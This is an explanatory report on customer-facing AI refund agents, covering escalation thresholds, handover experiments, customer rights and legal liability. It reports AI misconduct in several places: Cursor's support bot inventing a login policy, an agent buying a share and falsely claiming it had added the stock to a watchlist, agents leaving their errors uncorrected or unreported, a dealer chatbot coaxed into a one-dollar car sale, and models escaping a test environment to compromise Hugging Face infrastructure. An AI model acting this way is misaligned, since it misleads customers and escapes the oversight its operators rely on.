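Staffing can be the hardest part. If the agent hands over 500 conversations a day and each takes eight minutes, they add up to about 67 hours of work. Over a 12-hour day, that would keep 5.6 employees busy on average, but customers arrive irregularly, so keeping waits short takes more staff. According to Erlang C, the standard queueing formula for call centres, 68% of customers would wait more than three minutes with six employees on duty, and about 4% with nine. With nine, the retailer would pay for 108 hours a day to cover 67 hours of conversations,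 unless the employees can do other work between handovers.

Some customers will still arrive when nobody is free. The agent should tell them how long the wait is, offer a call back at a stated time and give them a case number. It should also pause any return deadline, so that the customer does not lose a right by waiting. It should not refuse the refund because no employee has answered, since the outcome would then depend on the retailer's staffing. The agent can grant very small refunds without waiting for an employee, because paying $5 to someone who may not be entitled to it costs less than the $6 for a person to check.

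The case ends when the customer has received a decision and the employee has recorded the reason for it and whether the agent would have got it right. The retailer needs these records to set the threshold for low confidence, because they show how accurate the agent is on the cases it hands over.

### The escalation threshold

The escalation threshold is the estimated probability of being right below which the agent must hand the case over. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive it from two costs. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is right, *c*ₗ the cost of a person's time and *c*ᵥᵥ the cost of an error. If the agent acts, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *c*ᵥᵥ. If it hands the case over, the cost is *c*ₗ. Handing over is cheaper when

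*p* < 1 − *c*ₗ / *c*ᵥᵥ

For the refund agent, the threshold is 1 − 6/60 = 90%. If the agent has an 80% chance of being right, the conversation should go to a person, because the expected cost of an error is $12 and having a person handle it costs $6.

The 90% threshold assumes that the person is always right. If staff decide 3% of the cases wrongly, each handover adds an expected error cost of 0.03 × $60 = $1.80. This raises the full cost from $6 to $7.80 and lowers the threshold to 1 − 7.80/60 = 87%. Paying staff to wait for customers also lowers the threshold. If the pay for all 108 hours is divided among the 500 handovers, each one costs about $9.70 instead of $6, which by itself would reduce the threshold from 90% to 84%.

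If an agent's estimates of its own accuracy are wrong, the effective threshold shifts without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose the retailer sets the threshold at 90%, but the agent's estimates are 8 percentage points too high. The agent then acts whenever its true probability of being right is at least 82%. At 82%, the expected cost of an error is $10.80, which is $4.80 more than the cost of having a person decide. If the estimates are too low, the retailer wastes money on handing over cases the agent could have decided.

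The threshold also depends on whose losses the retailer counts. The $60 is only the retailer's own cost, and the customer with the boots loses another $140. If the retailer included her loss, an error would cost $200 and the threshold would rise to 97%. The agent would then hand over all orders that arrive in several parcels, which it keeps under the 90% threshold because it is right on 94% of them.

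The agent was right in only 6 of the investigator's 20 replays (30%), so even the 90% rule would have caught her case if the agent's confidence had matched its accuracy. Having the agent decide each request several times before it replies can reveal such cases, because its decisions may differ. With three runs, the chance of differing decisions in her case is 1 − 0.7³ − 0.3³ = 63%. This method misses errors that the agent makes every time, such as those caused by a mistyped return period.

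A cheaper kind of handover justifies a higher threshold. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* lets an agent ask an employee a short question without leaving the conversation, for example when a customer with two orders mentions cancelling only one. If a returns employee needs one minute to say which delivery date counts, the answer costs $0.75 instead of $6, and the threshold rises to nearly 99%. Asking about all 200 split deliveries would cost $150 a day and could prevent $720 in errors. The protocol allows a default answer if nobody replies in time. For a refund, the default should be to leave the request open.

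### How language models choose when to escalate

The formula is only useful if the agent follows it, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models without guidance differ greatly in when they escalate. They gave eight models real decisions to predict, including whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking and whether a lender would approve a loan. For each case, they told the model how accurate a simple statistical rule was for cases of that kind. The model made its prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. From these choices the researchers estimated each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it escalated half the time.

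| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of the cases even if its predictions were always right. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the researchers had not yet told the models how to weigh errors against handovers. But if a retailer replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini, from the same family, handovers could fall sharply without any change in its policy. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, and neither size nor family predicted the threshold, so the retailer has to measure it again with each new model.

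The models' estimates of their own accuracy were also often wrong. With the accuracy statement removed, the estimates inferred from their escalations were too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). Averages can hide these errors. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but it was up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on spotting toxic comments. A retailer should therefore check the agent's confidence separately for each type of request.

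Telling the models about the costs helped some of them. In these tests an error cost four times as much as a handover, so the correct threshold was 75%, and the researchers scored how often each model made the cheaper choice:

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No information on costs | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning before deciding | 61.9% | 73.2% |
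| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on examples in which the error rate was written out and multiplied by the cost before the decision was made. The model then made almost no mistakes, even on a type of decision not included in its training.

This success depended on telling the model the accuracy. Without it, the trained model did the arithmetic correctly but invented an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and its score fell to about 84%. When an error cost four times as much as a handover, the score fell to between 48% and 68%. A refund agent has no such figure unless the retailer supplies one, so the retailer should give the agent error rates from the retailer's own reviews and closed cases. The retailer can also have code make the decision instead of the model, by comparing those rates with the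 threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested only decisions with two options and fixed costs, and refund conversations may not fit that pattern.

### The Alibaba experiment

What happens after a handover matters as much as its timing. The most detailed evidence comes from *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which analyses an experiment on Taobao, a shopping site run by the Chinese company Alibaba. The experiment ran from 15 to 31 August 2024 and involved 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of the workers to supervise an AI agent, while the other 345 worked without it.

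The agent handled only standardised requests. Just 5.8% of all chats qualified, and supervisors continued to handle the rest. Supervisors could take over the agent's chats whenever they saw fit. Two algorithms also monitored those chats and transferred any in which the agent couldn't handle the request or the customer seemed frustrated.

Wang and colleagues compared the two groups of workers before and after the agent's introduction. Because Alibaba had assigned the workers at random, these results are good evidence of what the agent caused:

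| Chats | Length | Rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3% shorter | No clear change |
| Suitable for the agent | 15% shorter | 0.41 lower |
| Unsuitable for the agent | 2% shorter | 0.09 higher |

Customers whose chats went to the agent were served faster but liked the service less. The other customers benefited slightly, probably because supervisors switched between chats less often and gave theirs more attention. In the main analysis, the share of customers who came back about the same problem within seven days did not clearly change, but an hourly analysis found that it rose by 2.5 percentage points for chats that suited the agent.

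To study the handovers, the researchers divided 11,069 of the agent's chats into four groups and matched each chat with a similar one that a worker had handled alone. The matching criteria included the topic, the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, and the worker's past performance.

| How the handover happened | Chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm found the request beyond the agent | 4,879 (44.1%) | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
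| Algorithm detected frustration | 954 (8.6%) | 50% longer | 6.0 points higher | 0.93 lower |
| Supervisor took over unprompted | 1,362 (12.3%) | 10% longer | 3.2 points lower (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
| No handover | 3,874 (35.0%) | 48% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |

(The lengths in both tables are converted from the paper's logarithmic estimates. The paper reads those estimates directly as percentages, so it has 64.6% instead of 48% in the last row.)

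Chats that staff took over because they were too difficult for the agent lasted longer, but customers rated them as highly as chats that a person had handled from the start. Chats with frustrated customers went badly on every measure. These handovers tended to come late in the conversation, when the customer's mood had already worsened, and the workers who took over made less effort. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with about 10 in the other two groups, and were less likely to offer explanations or follow up unprompted. Their messages showed about as much empathy as those in the other groups. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers held back because they thought they had already lost the customer.

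The matched comparisons are weaker evidence than the randomised ones. The researchers matched chats on how they began but grouped them by what happened later. Every customer in the frustrated group had become frustrated, while many in the matched chats presumably stayed calm, so part of the gap in ratings reflects the customers' anger rather than the timing of the handover. Supervisors may also have chosen to take over chats they thought they could save. Nobody randomly varied the timing, so it is plausible but unproven that an earlier handover would have helped.

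Pay may also have contributed. Workers normally earned a bonus for quality, but their pay for chats suited to the agent depended on how many they handled, so they apparently gained little by rescuing one that was going badly. This pay arrangement applied to all the groups, so it does not explain why frustrated customers received less effort, but a retailer could easily avoid it.

Alibaba built the agent in May 2024, so it is much weaker than current models. People had to take over 65% of its chats, but a modern agent would probably need far less help with standard requests. The workers' reaction to angry customers is less likely to have changed. The refund agent's distress trigger should therefore respond to early signs, such as a customer repeating a question, even though this produces more false alarms. The person who takes over should also have the authority to offer something the agent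 could not.

Alibaba's results don't settle who should receive the handovers. Specialist supervisors might notice trouble sooner, but they would deal mostly with customers the agent had already annoyed and could become less familiar with ordinary cases. The workers in the experiment both supervised the agent and handled ordinary cases, which produced the small benefit for other customers but may have delayed some handovers.

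### Rights to reach a person

In some places customers can insist on a handover. Spain's Law 10/2025, which the country's official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2025), published on 27 December 2025, bans companies from using chatbots or answering machines as their only customer service. A customer who is dealing with a bot can ask for a person at any moment, from the start of the conversation. The law also sets standards for what happens next:

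- The company must answer 95% of such requests within three minutes on average.
- A customer who is dissatisfied with the employee can ask for a supervisor. If the company cannot transfer them within three minutes, it may call back on the same working day.
- The company may not cut a customer off because the wait has been long.
- It must resolve complaints within 15 working days, or answer within five days if they concern billing or undue charges, and it may not close a case just because its own deadline has passed.

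The law covers basic services such as energy, water and passenger transport, though sector rules take precedence for banks and telecoms companies. It also covers other businesses that sell to consumers in Spain, wherever they are based, if they had at least 250 employees, a turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million in the previous year. Companies have had a year to adapt, and the deadline is 28 December 2026, according to *Cuenta atrás para adaptarse a la Ley de Servicios de Atención* (Salvador, 2026). There is therefore no record yet of how well the full rules work.

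Two of its less prominent provisions could matter a great deal to a retailer. One requires customer service to be open whenever the business is, which for online sales means whenever customers can buy. A web shop that takes orders at night therefore appears to need staff at night. The other makes the company prove that it complied, so its log must show when each customer asked for a person and when one replied.

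The European Union has a narrower right, which covers financial services bought at a distance. Under Directive 2023/2673, customers can request human intervention where the seller uses chatbots or automated advice, so that they better understand what the contract would mean for their finances, according to a summary by the European Parliament. The directive has applied since 19 June 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023), and the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026) describes the Irish regulations that put it into effect. The right does not cover a request for a refund on boots, for example, although Wilson's *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot* (2026), a report for the Irish broadcaster Newstalk, presented it as a right for shoppers in general. LexisNexis' *EU consumer law and AI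 chatbots* (2025) noted that the EU had no right to deal with a person that applied across all sectors.

American regulators and legislators have raised the same concern. In June 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned that banks' chatbots could trap customers in "doom loops" of unhelpful replies. In August 2024 the Biden administration announced plans for a rule that would let customers of financial companies reach a person by pressing a single button. In July 2025 Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act, which would require companies to disclose their use of AI and to transfer customers on request to a person in the United States. None of these steps by itself gave customers an enforceable right.

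### The incentive to suppress handovers

Companies often judge a service agent by its containment rate, the share of cases it closes without staff. A customer who gives up and leaves can count as a success by this measure. Some providers also charge for each case the agent resolves alone, so they earn more when fewer customers reach a person.

Suppose 60 of the day's conversations contain 15 of the refund agent's 20 errors. If the agent keeps all 60, those 15 errors cost the retailer $900. Handing them to staff costs $360 for their time and about $108 for their mistakes, so the retailer saves $432. But the $360 comes out of the service department's budget, while most of the $900 may show up elsewhere as lost customers and disputed payments. A manager with a containment target will do better by leaving these cases with the agent.

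Handing over fewer cases is sometimes right. The 500 daily handovers cost $3,000 in staff time, while all of the agent's errors would cost $1,200, so preventing errors cannot justify most of the handovers. Customers who ask for a person may account for many, and serving them has a value that the $60 does not measure. If the agent hands over the rest because it is too cautious, the retailer should look for the cause. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* treats a high rate of abstention as a possible sign of missing tools, gaps in the agent's information or unclear policies, all of which the retailer can fix without making it harder for customers to reach a person.

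A containment rate does not measure customer satisfaction. Alibaba's chats without a handover were by far the shortest, and their customers came back no more often than those of human workers, but customers rated these chats 0.86 points lower. A manager who saw only chat length and repeat contacts would probably consider them the agent's best work. Since repeat contacts did not rise, the agent may well have solved these customers' problems, and Wang and colleagues suspect that people disliked its style of communication. Only about one chat in six received a rating, so the retailer would also need reviewers to check a sample of closed cases.

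A better target would count a case as closed only if the decision was right and the customer did not have to contact the retailer again. The retailer should report this figure alongside the share of requests for a person that it granted, how long those customers waited and how many left before anyone answered. It should ask customers for ratings only after the case is over, and Spanish law forbids companies to ask earlier.

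## Correcting errors and compensating customers

Some wrong decisions will get past the escalation rules, and reviewers will find others only days later. Once the retailer knows of an error, it has to put things right for the customer who complained and for everyone else the error affected.

### Seven steps after an error

The table applies the same procedure to the refused boots and to a mistyped return period in the policy text.

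| Step | The refused boots | A wrong return period in the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the repetition | Pass all split deliveries to staff | Restore the previous text |
| Reverse the action | Grant the refund | Reopen the wrong refusals |
| Tell the customer | Explain that the agent counted from the wrong delivery | Write to everyone affected, including those who never complained |
| Compensate | Pay any costs the refusal caused | Do the same for each customer |
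| Search the log | Look for other refusals of split deliveries | Look for every conversation that used the wrong text |
| Fix the cause | Have the return-period check look up each item's delivery date | Have a second person compare each new version with the approved policy |
| Record the decision | Note who decided, what the retailer paid and what it changed | Add when the error began and ended, and how many customers it affected |

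The retailer can stop an error from recurring before it knows the cause. If it notices a run of odd refusals, it can withdraw the agent's refund tool and send requests to staff while an investigator traces the error. Whoever changes the agent should first save its prompt, policy text and settings so that the investigator can replay the case.

The customer with the boots should not have to wait for the search to finish. The retailer already owed her the $140. Compensation should cover any further costs the error caused her, such as a bank charge, and perhaps include a small sum for her trouble. In its letter, the retailer should admit the mistake, use the trace to explain it, and give the payment date and the name of someone she can contact if she disagrees.

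### Finding everyone affected

Suppose version 15 of the returns policy goes live with a typing error that gives customers 20 days to return goods instead of 30, and a reviewer notices ten days later. By then the agent has held 20,000 conversations. If only one in ten of the wrongly refused customers complains, a retailer that relies on complaints to find them will miss 90% of the people it owes money.

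The log can lead it to the others, because each trace includes the policy version that the agent retrieved. The retailer narrows the search in stages:

| Search | Conversations |
|---|---|
| All conversations in the ten days | 20,000 |
| The agent retrieved version 15 | 6,000 |
| It then refused a refund as too late | 260 |
| The goods came back within 30 days of delivery | 180 |

In the last stage, a program repeats the return-period check with the correct figure, using the dates in each trace. It finds that 180 refusals were wrong and that the other 80 customers were too late under either rule. Letting the wrong refusals stand would cost the retailer $10,800. Having an employee check each one before the retailer pays would cost $1,080.

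Customers who never asked for a refund are harder to find. Suppose the agent told another 900 customers who asked about returns that they had 20 days instead of 30. Order records show that 400 of them kept goods they could have sent back between day 21 and day 30. Most of them probably wanted to keep the goods, but some didn't try to return them because of the agent's answer, and the log doesn't show which. The retailer can write to all 400 and offer a new deadline, which costs little because few people return things they like.

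Staff may also have repeated the error. If the agent's handover notes quoted version 15, an employee in a hurry may have relied on them to refuse a refund, so the search should cover those cases. Some people who asked about the return period were not logged in, and the retailer may be able to reach them only through a notice on its returns page.

A search by policy version misses any conversation with an incomplete trace. Reading a random sample of the remaining 14,000 conversations is a weak safeguard. If an employee reads 300 and finds nothing, up to 1% of the rest, or about 140 conversations, could still contain the error. A better check is to recalculate the deadline for every return refused as late during the ten days, whichever policy version its trace shows. This works because checking a deadline takes only simple arithmetic. If the wrong text had concerned what counts as "unused",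 someone would have to read each case.

### Whether agents can repair their own errors

*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested how well agents can correct their own mistakes after being told about them. Most earlier tests inserted faults that are easy to notice, such as a tool that stops working. An agent's own errors usually produce no warning. For example, an agent that turns on roaming for the wrong phone line gets a normal success message.

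The researchers therefore collected natural errors from 4,568 attempts at simulated tasks by ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They selected 129 errors, of which 38 came from telecom and banking service with a simulated customer, 37 from series of scripted requests, and 54 from AppWorld, a simulation of personal apps. For each error, they restored the situation immediately afterwards and had different models continue from there with four levels of help. Twelve models produced 5,760 continuations. The table gives the share in which the model recovered completely:

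| Help | What the model received | Best model | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The conversation so far | 16% | 2% |
| Notice | A sentence saying that an earlier action was a mistake | 15% | 2% |
| Location | The action that was wrong | 16% | 2% |
| Repair guidance | What the action had changed and, where the researchers knew one, a way to undo it | 27% | 5% |

The researchers did not run the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, on AppWorld. These rates include errors that no model could have fixed. With repair guidance, GPT-6.1-sol recovered completely from 54% of the 37 errors outside AppWorld for which the researchers had demonstrated a fix.

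Dokme and colleagues scored separately whether the agent completed the task, corrected the error and told the customer, because an agent can do any of these without the others. Suppose the refund agent pays the $140 twice and can still cancel a payment:

| What the agent does next | Task completed | Error corrected | Customer told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms the refund and closes the case | Yes | No | No |
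| Cancels both payments and explains the mistake | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cancels one payment and says nothing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cancels one payment and explains the mistake | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last row describes a complete recovery. In AppWorld, 84 continuations passed the test for the original task, but 40 of them left the error, sometimes a duplicate payment, uncorrected. A retailer that counted only completed tasks would have considered all 84 successful.

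With repair guidance, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of the 38 telecom and banking errors but never achieved what the customer wanted. On the 18 telecom errors with a demonstrated fix, gpt-oss-20b told the customer about the error 61% of the time but corrected none. Without repair guidance, GPT-6.1-sol told the customer about these errors in 74% of runs. No other model did so in more than 6%, even when the researchers had pointed out the wrong action.

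In the scripted tasks, the agent corrected the error in 84 runs with repair guidance, but later undid the correction in 13 of them. The retailer should therefore check the customer's account again when the case closes.

Models are quickly getting better at recovering from errors. Without repair guidance, GPT-5.5 never recovered completely in 54 runs on the 18 telecom errors, while GPT-6.1-sol did so 20 times. With guidance, GPT-6.1-sol recovered completely 44 times. Both models ran with low reasoning effort, so they may be capable of more. A smaller test on retail tasks is closer to the refund agent's work but included only five open-weight models. They recovered completely in 4 of 60 runs with repair guidance and in none without it.

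The benchmark has weaknesses, since most continuations started from another model's error and software selected most of the errors without individual review. But it is still useful to a retailer because it shows that most models improved little when told only which action was wrong, and improved more when also told what it had changed and how to undo it. The retailer should write down this information for each common error, and have ordinary software or an employee make the correction where possible.

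Those instructions should also specify when to ask the customer first. When the repair guidance required GPT-6.1-sol to ask before correcting an error, its successful recoveries took a median of 15 model calls, compared with 11 without that guidance. Dokme and colleagues didn't require agents to ask, because the correction only restored what the customer already had. The retailer could likewise let its agent reverse a wrong refusal without asking, but should require it to ask before taking money back.

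### Errors that nobody can undo

The researchers proved from the simulators' code that 15 of the 129 errors had no fix. In one case, a user asked an agent to add Zeta Corp stock to a watchlist. The agent had no tool for this, so it placed an order to buy one share and told the user that it had added the stock. The trading system could cancel the order but not remove it from the records. Counting this error as unfixable is strict, since a cancelled order would do most customers little harm. But the researchers could not establish whether another 57 errors had a fix, so the true number of unfixable errors may be higher.

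They also examined when an error became impossible to fix in 30 runs of the scripted tasks. In nine runs they could identify the exact moment, and it was always when the agent took the wrong action. In 14 the error was still fixable at the end of the run, and the other seven were unclear. Noticing the error sooner would not have helped in the nine runs, so a check would have had to come before the action.

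Before launch, the retailer should test whether staff can undo each action the agent can take. Staff can easily reverse a refusal, but may never recover money paid to the wrong person. If staff cannot undo an action, the agent should need their approval first, or they should do it themselves. People who approve many actions start to miss bad ones, so making the action reversible is often better. For example, if the payment system holds every refund over $100 for an hour before sending it to the bank, staff or an automated check can still cancel a wrong one.

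### Cursor's invented login policy

An agent can also do damage by giving customers false information, even if it doesn't pay or refuse anything. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI code editor made by Anysphere, were logged out when they switched devices. Fortune reported that some wrote to customer support and received an email from "Sam" saying this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Sam was an AI bot and had made up the policy. The story spread on Reddit and on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and some users reported cancelling their subscriptions.

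Co-founder Michael Truell replied on Reddit, "We have no such policy," and confirmed that customers could use Cursor on several machines, according to eWeek. He blamed the email on a "front-line AI support bot" and later explained that a security update had caused the logouts. He also apologised, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which quotes The Register. The company refunded the developer who had raised the problem, fixed the fault behind the logouts and began labelling AI replies.

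Anysphere was right to correct the false statement in public, because many people who had read about the policy had never written to support. The labels may make customers more suspicious of an odd answer, but they don't prevent the bot from inventing another policy. A refund to one developer doesn't help others who received the same email or cancelled because of it. A company can search its sent emails for the invented policy to find the customers who received it, then write to those who have since cancelled.

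### Whether to honour an invented promise

Cursor's bot invented a restriction, so the company could withdraw it. If an agent invents a promise, withdrawing it takes something away from the customer. The law may force the company to keep the promise, but many cases never reach court, so the company also needs a policy for those.

Fairness mostly favours the customer. The company chose to let the agent speak for it, and *Courts to Companies* (PYMNTS, 2026) points out that an invented policy looks real when it comes through the company's own support channel. The customer's claim is strongest if they acted on the promise, as Moffatt did by buying the tickets. Someone who learns of the mistake before spending anything has lost much less. Making misinformed customers pay would not help those who received the correct answer, though the latter might object that they get less.

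When the sum is small, honouring the promise is also cheaper than breaking it. Suppose the refund agent promises a customer a $25 voucher for a late parcel, but the retailer offers no such voucher. If breaking the promise costs the retailer $60, the same as any other wrong decision that stands, it loses less by paying the $25. But if the agent repeats the promise a thousand times, the vouchers would cost $25,000, so the retailer has good reason to find such errors quickly.

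The main argument against always paying is that some customers will try to extract promises. In 2023 a man got a California Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a new car for one dollar, an offer no reasonable customer would have believed. An employee who reads the trace can often tell whether the customer asked an ordinary question or spent ten messages coaxing the agent. If reading it costs $6 and one claim in ten is abusive, the check saves money only on promises worth more than $60 (6 ÷ 0.1), even if the employee spots every abuser. The retailer could pay smaller claims without this check but limit them to one per customer, because more people will try once they learn it works. Software should still confirm from the log that the agent made the promise, since anyone can fake a screenshot.

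A sensible policy would be to keep a promise if a reasonable customer would have believed it and the customer either acted on it or would receive only a small sum. For an expensive promise, the retailer can offer to undo the purchase instead. If the agent wrongly promised half off a $2,000 sofa that has already arrived, the retailer could offer to collect it for free and refund the full price. This is fair only if the customer loses nothing else. It would not have helped Moffatt, who had already flown.

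### Reporting incidents to authorities and databases

The EU AI Act requires companies to report some AI failures to the authorities. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
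- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

*Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the provider at most 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement (one that harms people in several EU countries). The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

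Providers need to stop errors quickly, but before informing the authorities, they may not carry out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists software updates and modified log files among the changes to consider. A lender can probably suspend a faulty credit agent immediately, but should notify the authorities before changing the agent's model or prompt.

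Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026 but has little practical effect. Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows that the 2026 amendments postponed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which do not include Article 73. But those sections contain the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and these rules apply to stand-alone systems such as credit scoring only from 2 December 2027.

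An ordinary wrong refund will fall outside Article 73 even then. The refund agent is not high-risk, and the Act requires reports only of serious incidents. The European Commission lists misclassifications and temporary downtime as examples of incidents or malfunctions, but providers have to report these only if they lead to one of the listed harms. Losing $140 is also far from the Commission's description of serious harm to property, which concerns damage that leaves something unfit for its purpose. The draft guidance covers interference with fundamental rights only if it is significant and on a large scale. If the retailer's agent decided who could pay in instalments and excluded people from certain neighbourhoods, the provider would have to report the exclusion.

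The Act may also not cover much more serious events. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had to report this, but Bastians and Herbosch (2026) warn in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that future incidents may not be reportable.

Voluntary databases have a lower threshold for including incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, lists the Cursor case as *Incident 1039* and describes the invented policy and the reported cancellations. A retailer can search such entries for failures to test for before launch, for example by asking its agent about a policy that doesn't exist. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, also runs an AI Incidents Monitor. The OECD's definition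 of an incident includes harms that are not serious, and it uses a separate term, "AI hazard", for events that could have caused harm.

These databases mostly contain publicised failures. Cursor's customers were programmers who posted on widely read forums, whereas a journalist might never hear about 180 shoppers who each lost a refund. The number of entries therefore cannot show how often customer-service agents make mistakes or which company's agent is best. The retailer's record of the mistyped return period would be more useful to other companies than most news reports because it shows the cause and the number of people affected. However, the retailer has little incentive to publish it.

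## Who is legally responsible to the customer

Most retailers would pay for the boots once somebody had read the trace. If this one refuses, the customer needs a legal claim that fits her case. She would normally bring it against the retailer, because she bought the boots there and has no contract with the company that supplied the agent.

### Five kinds of claim

The rules differ between countries, but five kinds of claim cover most disputes over a customer-facing agent:

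| Claim | What the customer must prove | Does it fit the refused boots? |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The contract gave her a right, and the company did not honour it | Yes |
| Consumer-protection law | The company misled her in a way that could affect a consumer's decision | Yes in the EU; it varies elsewhere |
| Misrepresentation | The company made an untrue statement, and she reasonably relied on it and lost money. For negligent misrepresentation, the company must also have been careless | Poorly |
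| Negligence | The company owed her a duty of care, failed in it and so caused her harm | Poorly |
| Product liability | A defective product injured her or damaged her property or data | No |

Her best claim is under the contract. The returns policy was part of the sale, so the retailer owed her a refund if she sent the boots back within 30 days of delivery. She needs the order confirmation, the policy, and proof of when the boots were delivered and when she sent them back. She doesn't have to prove anything about the AI. A claim for money due under a contract does not usually depend on fault, so it makes no difference whether an AI agent or an employee counted from the wrong day, or how carefully the retailer had tested its software.

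The retailer might reply that "delivery" meant the first parcel. Courts in many countries interpret ambiguous standard terms in the consumer's favour, and EU law requires them to. EU law also gives consumers 14 days to cancel an online purchase, counted from the last parcel when an order arrives in several. That right would have expired on 19 November, before she returned the boots, so her claim depends on the retailer's own promise of 30 days.

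Misrepresentation fits her case less well. The agent's statement that her return period had ended was untrue, but she lost out because the retailer kept her money, not because she acted on the statement. This claim suits customers who acted on a wrong answer, as Moffatt did. It also suits those who kept goods because of the mistyped 20-day period, but they would have to convince a court that they would otherwise have returned them, usually with only their own word as evidence.

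If the customer sued for negligence, she could point to the known failure in the retailer's file. But courts in common-law countries seldom award damages for purely financial losses caused by carelessness, except where someone relied on a careless statement. Negligence matters more when an error injures someone. If the agent told a customer that she could safely use an electric heater in her bathroom and she got a shock, she would have to show that a careful retailer would have prevented the advice.

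### Consumer-protection law and the Hamm ruling

EU law on unfair commercial practices prohibits false information about a consumer's rights if it is likely to change an average consumer's decision, including a decision to give up on a refund. A single error is enough to break this law. In 2015 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against UPC, a Hungarian cable company that had given one customer the wrong end date for the period he had paid for, even though the company had not meant to mislead him and he could have worked out the right date himself. Since May 2022, EU countries have also had to let consumers claim compensation for such practices themselves. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission enforces the federal ban on deceptive practices, and many state laws let consumers sue.

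The ruling most relevant to a retailer's agent also comes from this field. On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany decided a consumer association's case against Aesthetify, a cosmetic clinic. The clinic's chatbot had described its two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Both are doctors, but neither has that qualification. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the case with Moffatt's.

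The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, and that an outside firm had built it and trained it only on the clinic's own, correct material. The court still treated the answers as the clinic's own conduct. It regarded the chatbot as a technical means of talking to customers, over which the clinic had enough control. The clinic had demonstrated that control after the complaint, when it quickly stopped the false answers with a new prompt instruction and a filter for the German word for "specialist".

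The association did not have to prove carelessness, but the court added that the clinic would have lost even if carelessness had been required, because prospective patients would obviously ask about qualifications and the clinic could easily have prevented the false answer before launch. The judges left open whether a company is legally responsible for errors that a user provokes with leading questions.

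The court ordered the clinic to stop making the false claims and to pay the association €260 for its warning letter, but no patient received any money. The ruling was not final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

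Sixteen days later, the Munich Regional Court I reached a similar result about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to a search for a Munich publisher. The resulting overview confirmed the suspicion and linked the publisher and a related company to firms that trick people into subscriptions. None of the cited web pages made that connection. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) points out that the first page did not mention the publishers at all.

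Google argued that it was only displaying other people's content. Under earlier German rulings, a search engine has to act only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The court held that the overviews were Google's own statements because they had their own wording and structure and made claims that appeared in no source. Only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms. The court also noted that the publishers would otherwise have had little protection, since they could not sue the cited websites for claims they had never published.

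At the hearing, Google's lawyers argued that users know they must not blindly trust AI and can check the links. The court accepted that this might be true but did not think it removed liability. German press law already protects people against a false headline on a front page, even if the article inside the newspaper corrects it. The overview was likewise complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would lose much of its benefit if users had to check every link.

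On 28 May 2026, the court issued an interim injunction with fines of up to €250,000 for each repetition, and Google must pay 80% of the court costs. The judgment is not final, and Google has announced an appeal and describes the errors as "specific and narrow", according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* (2026).

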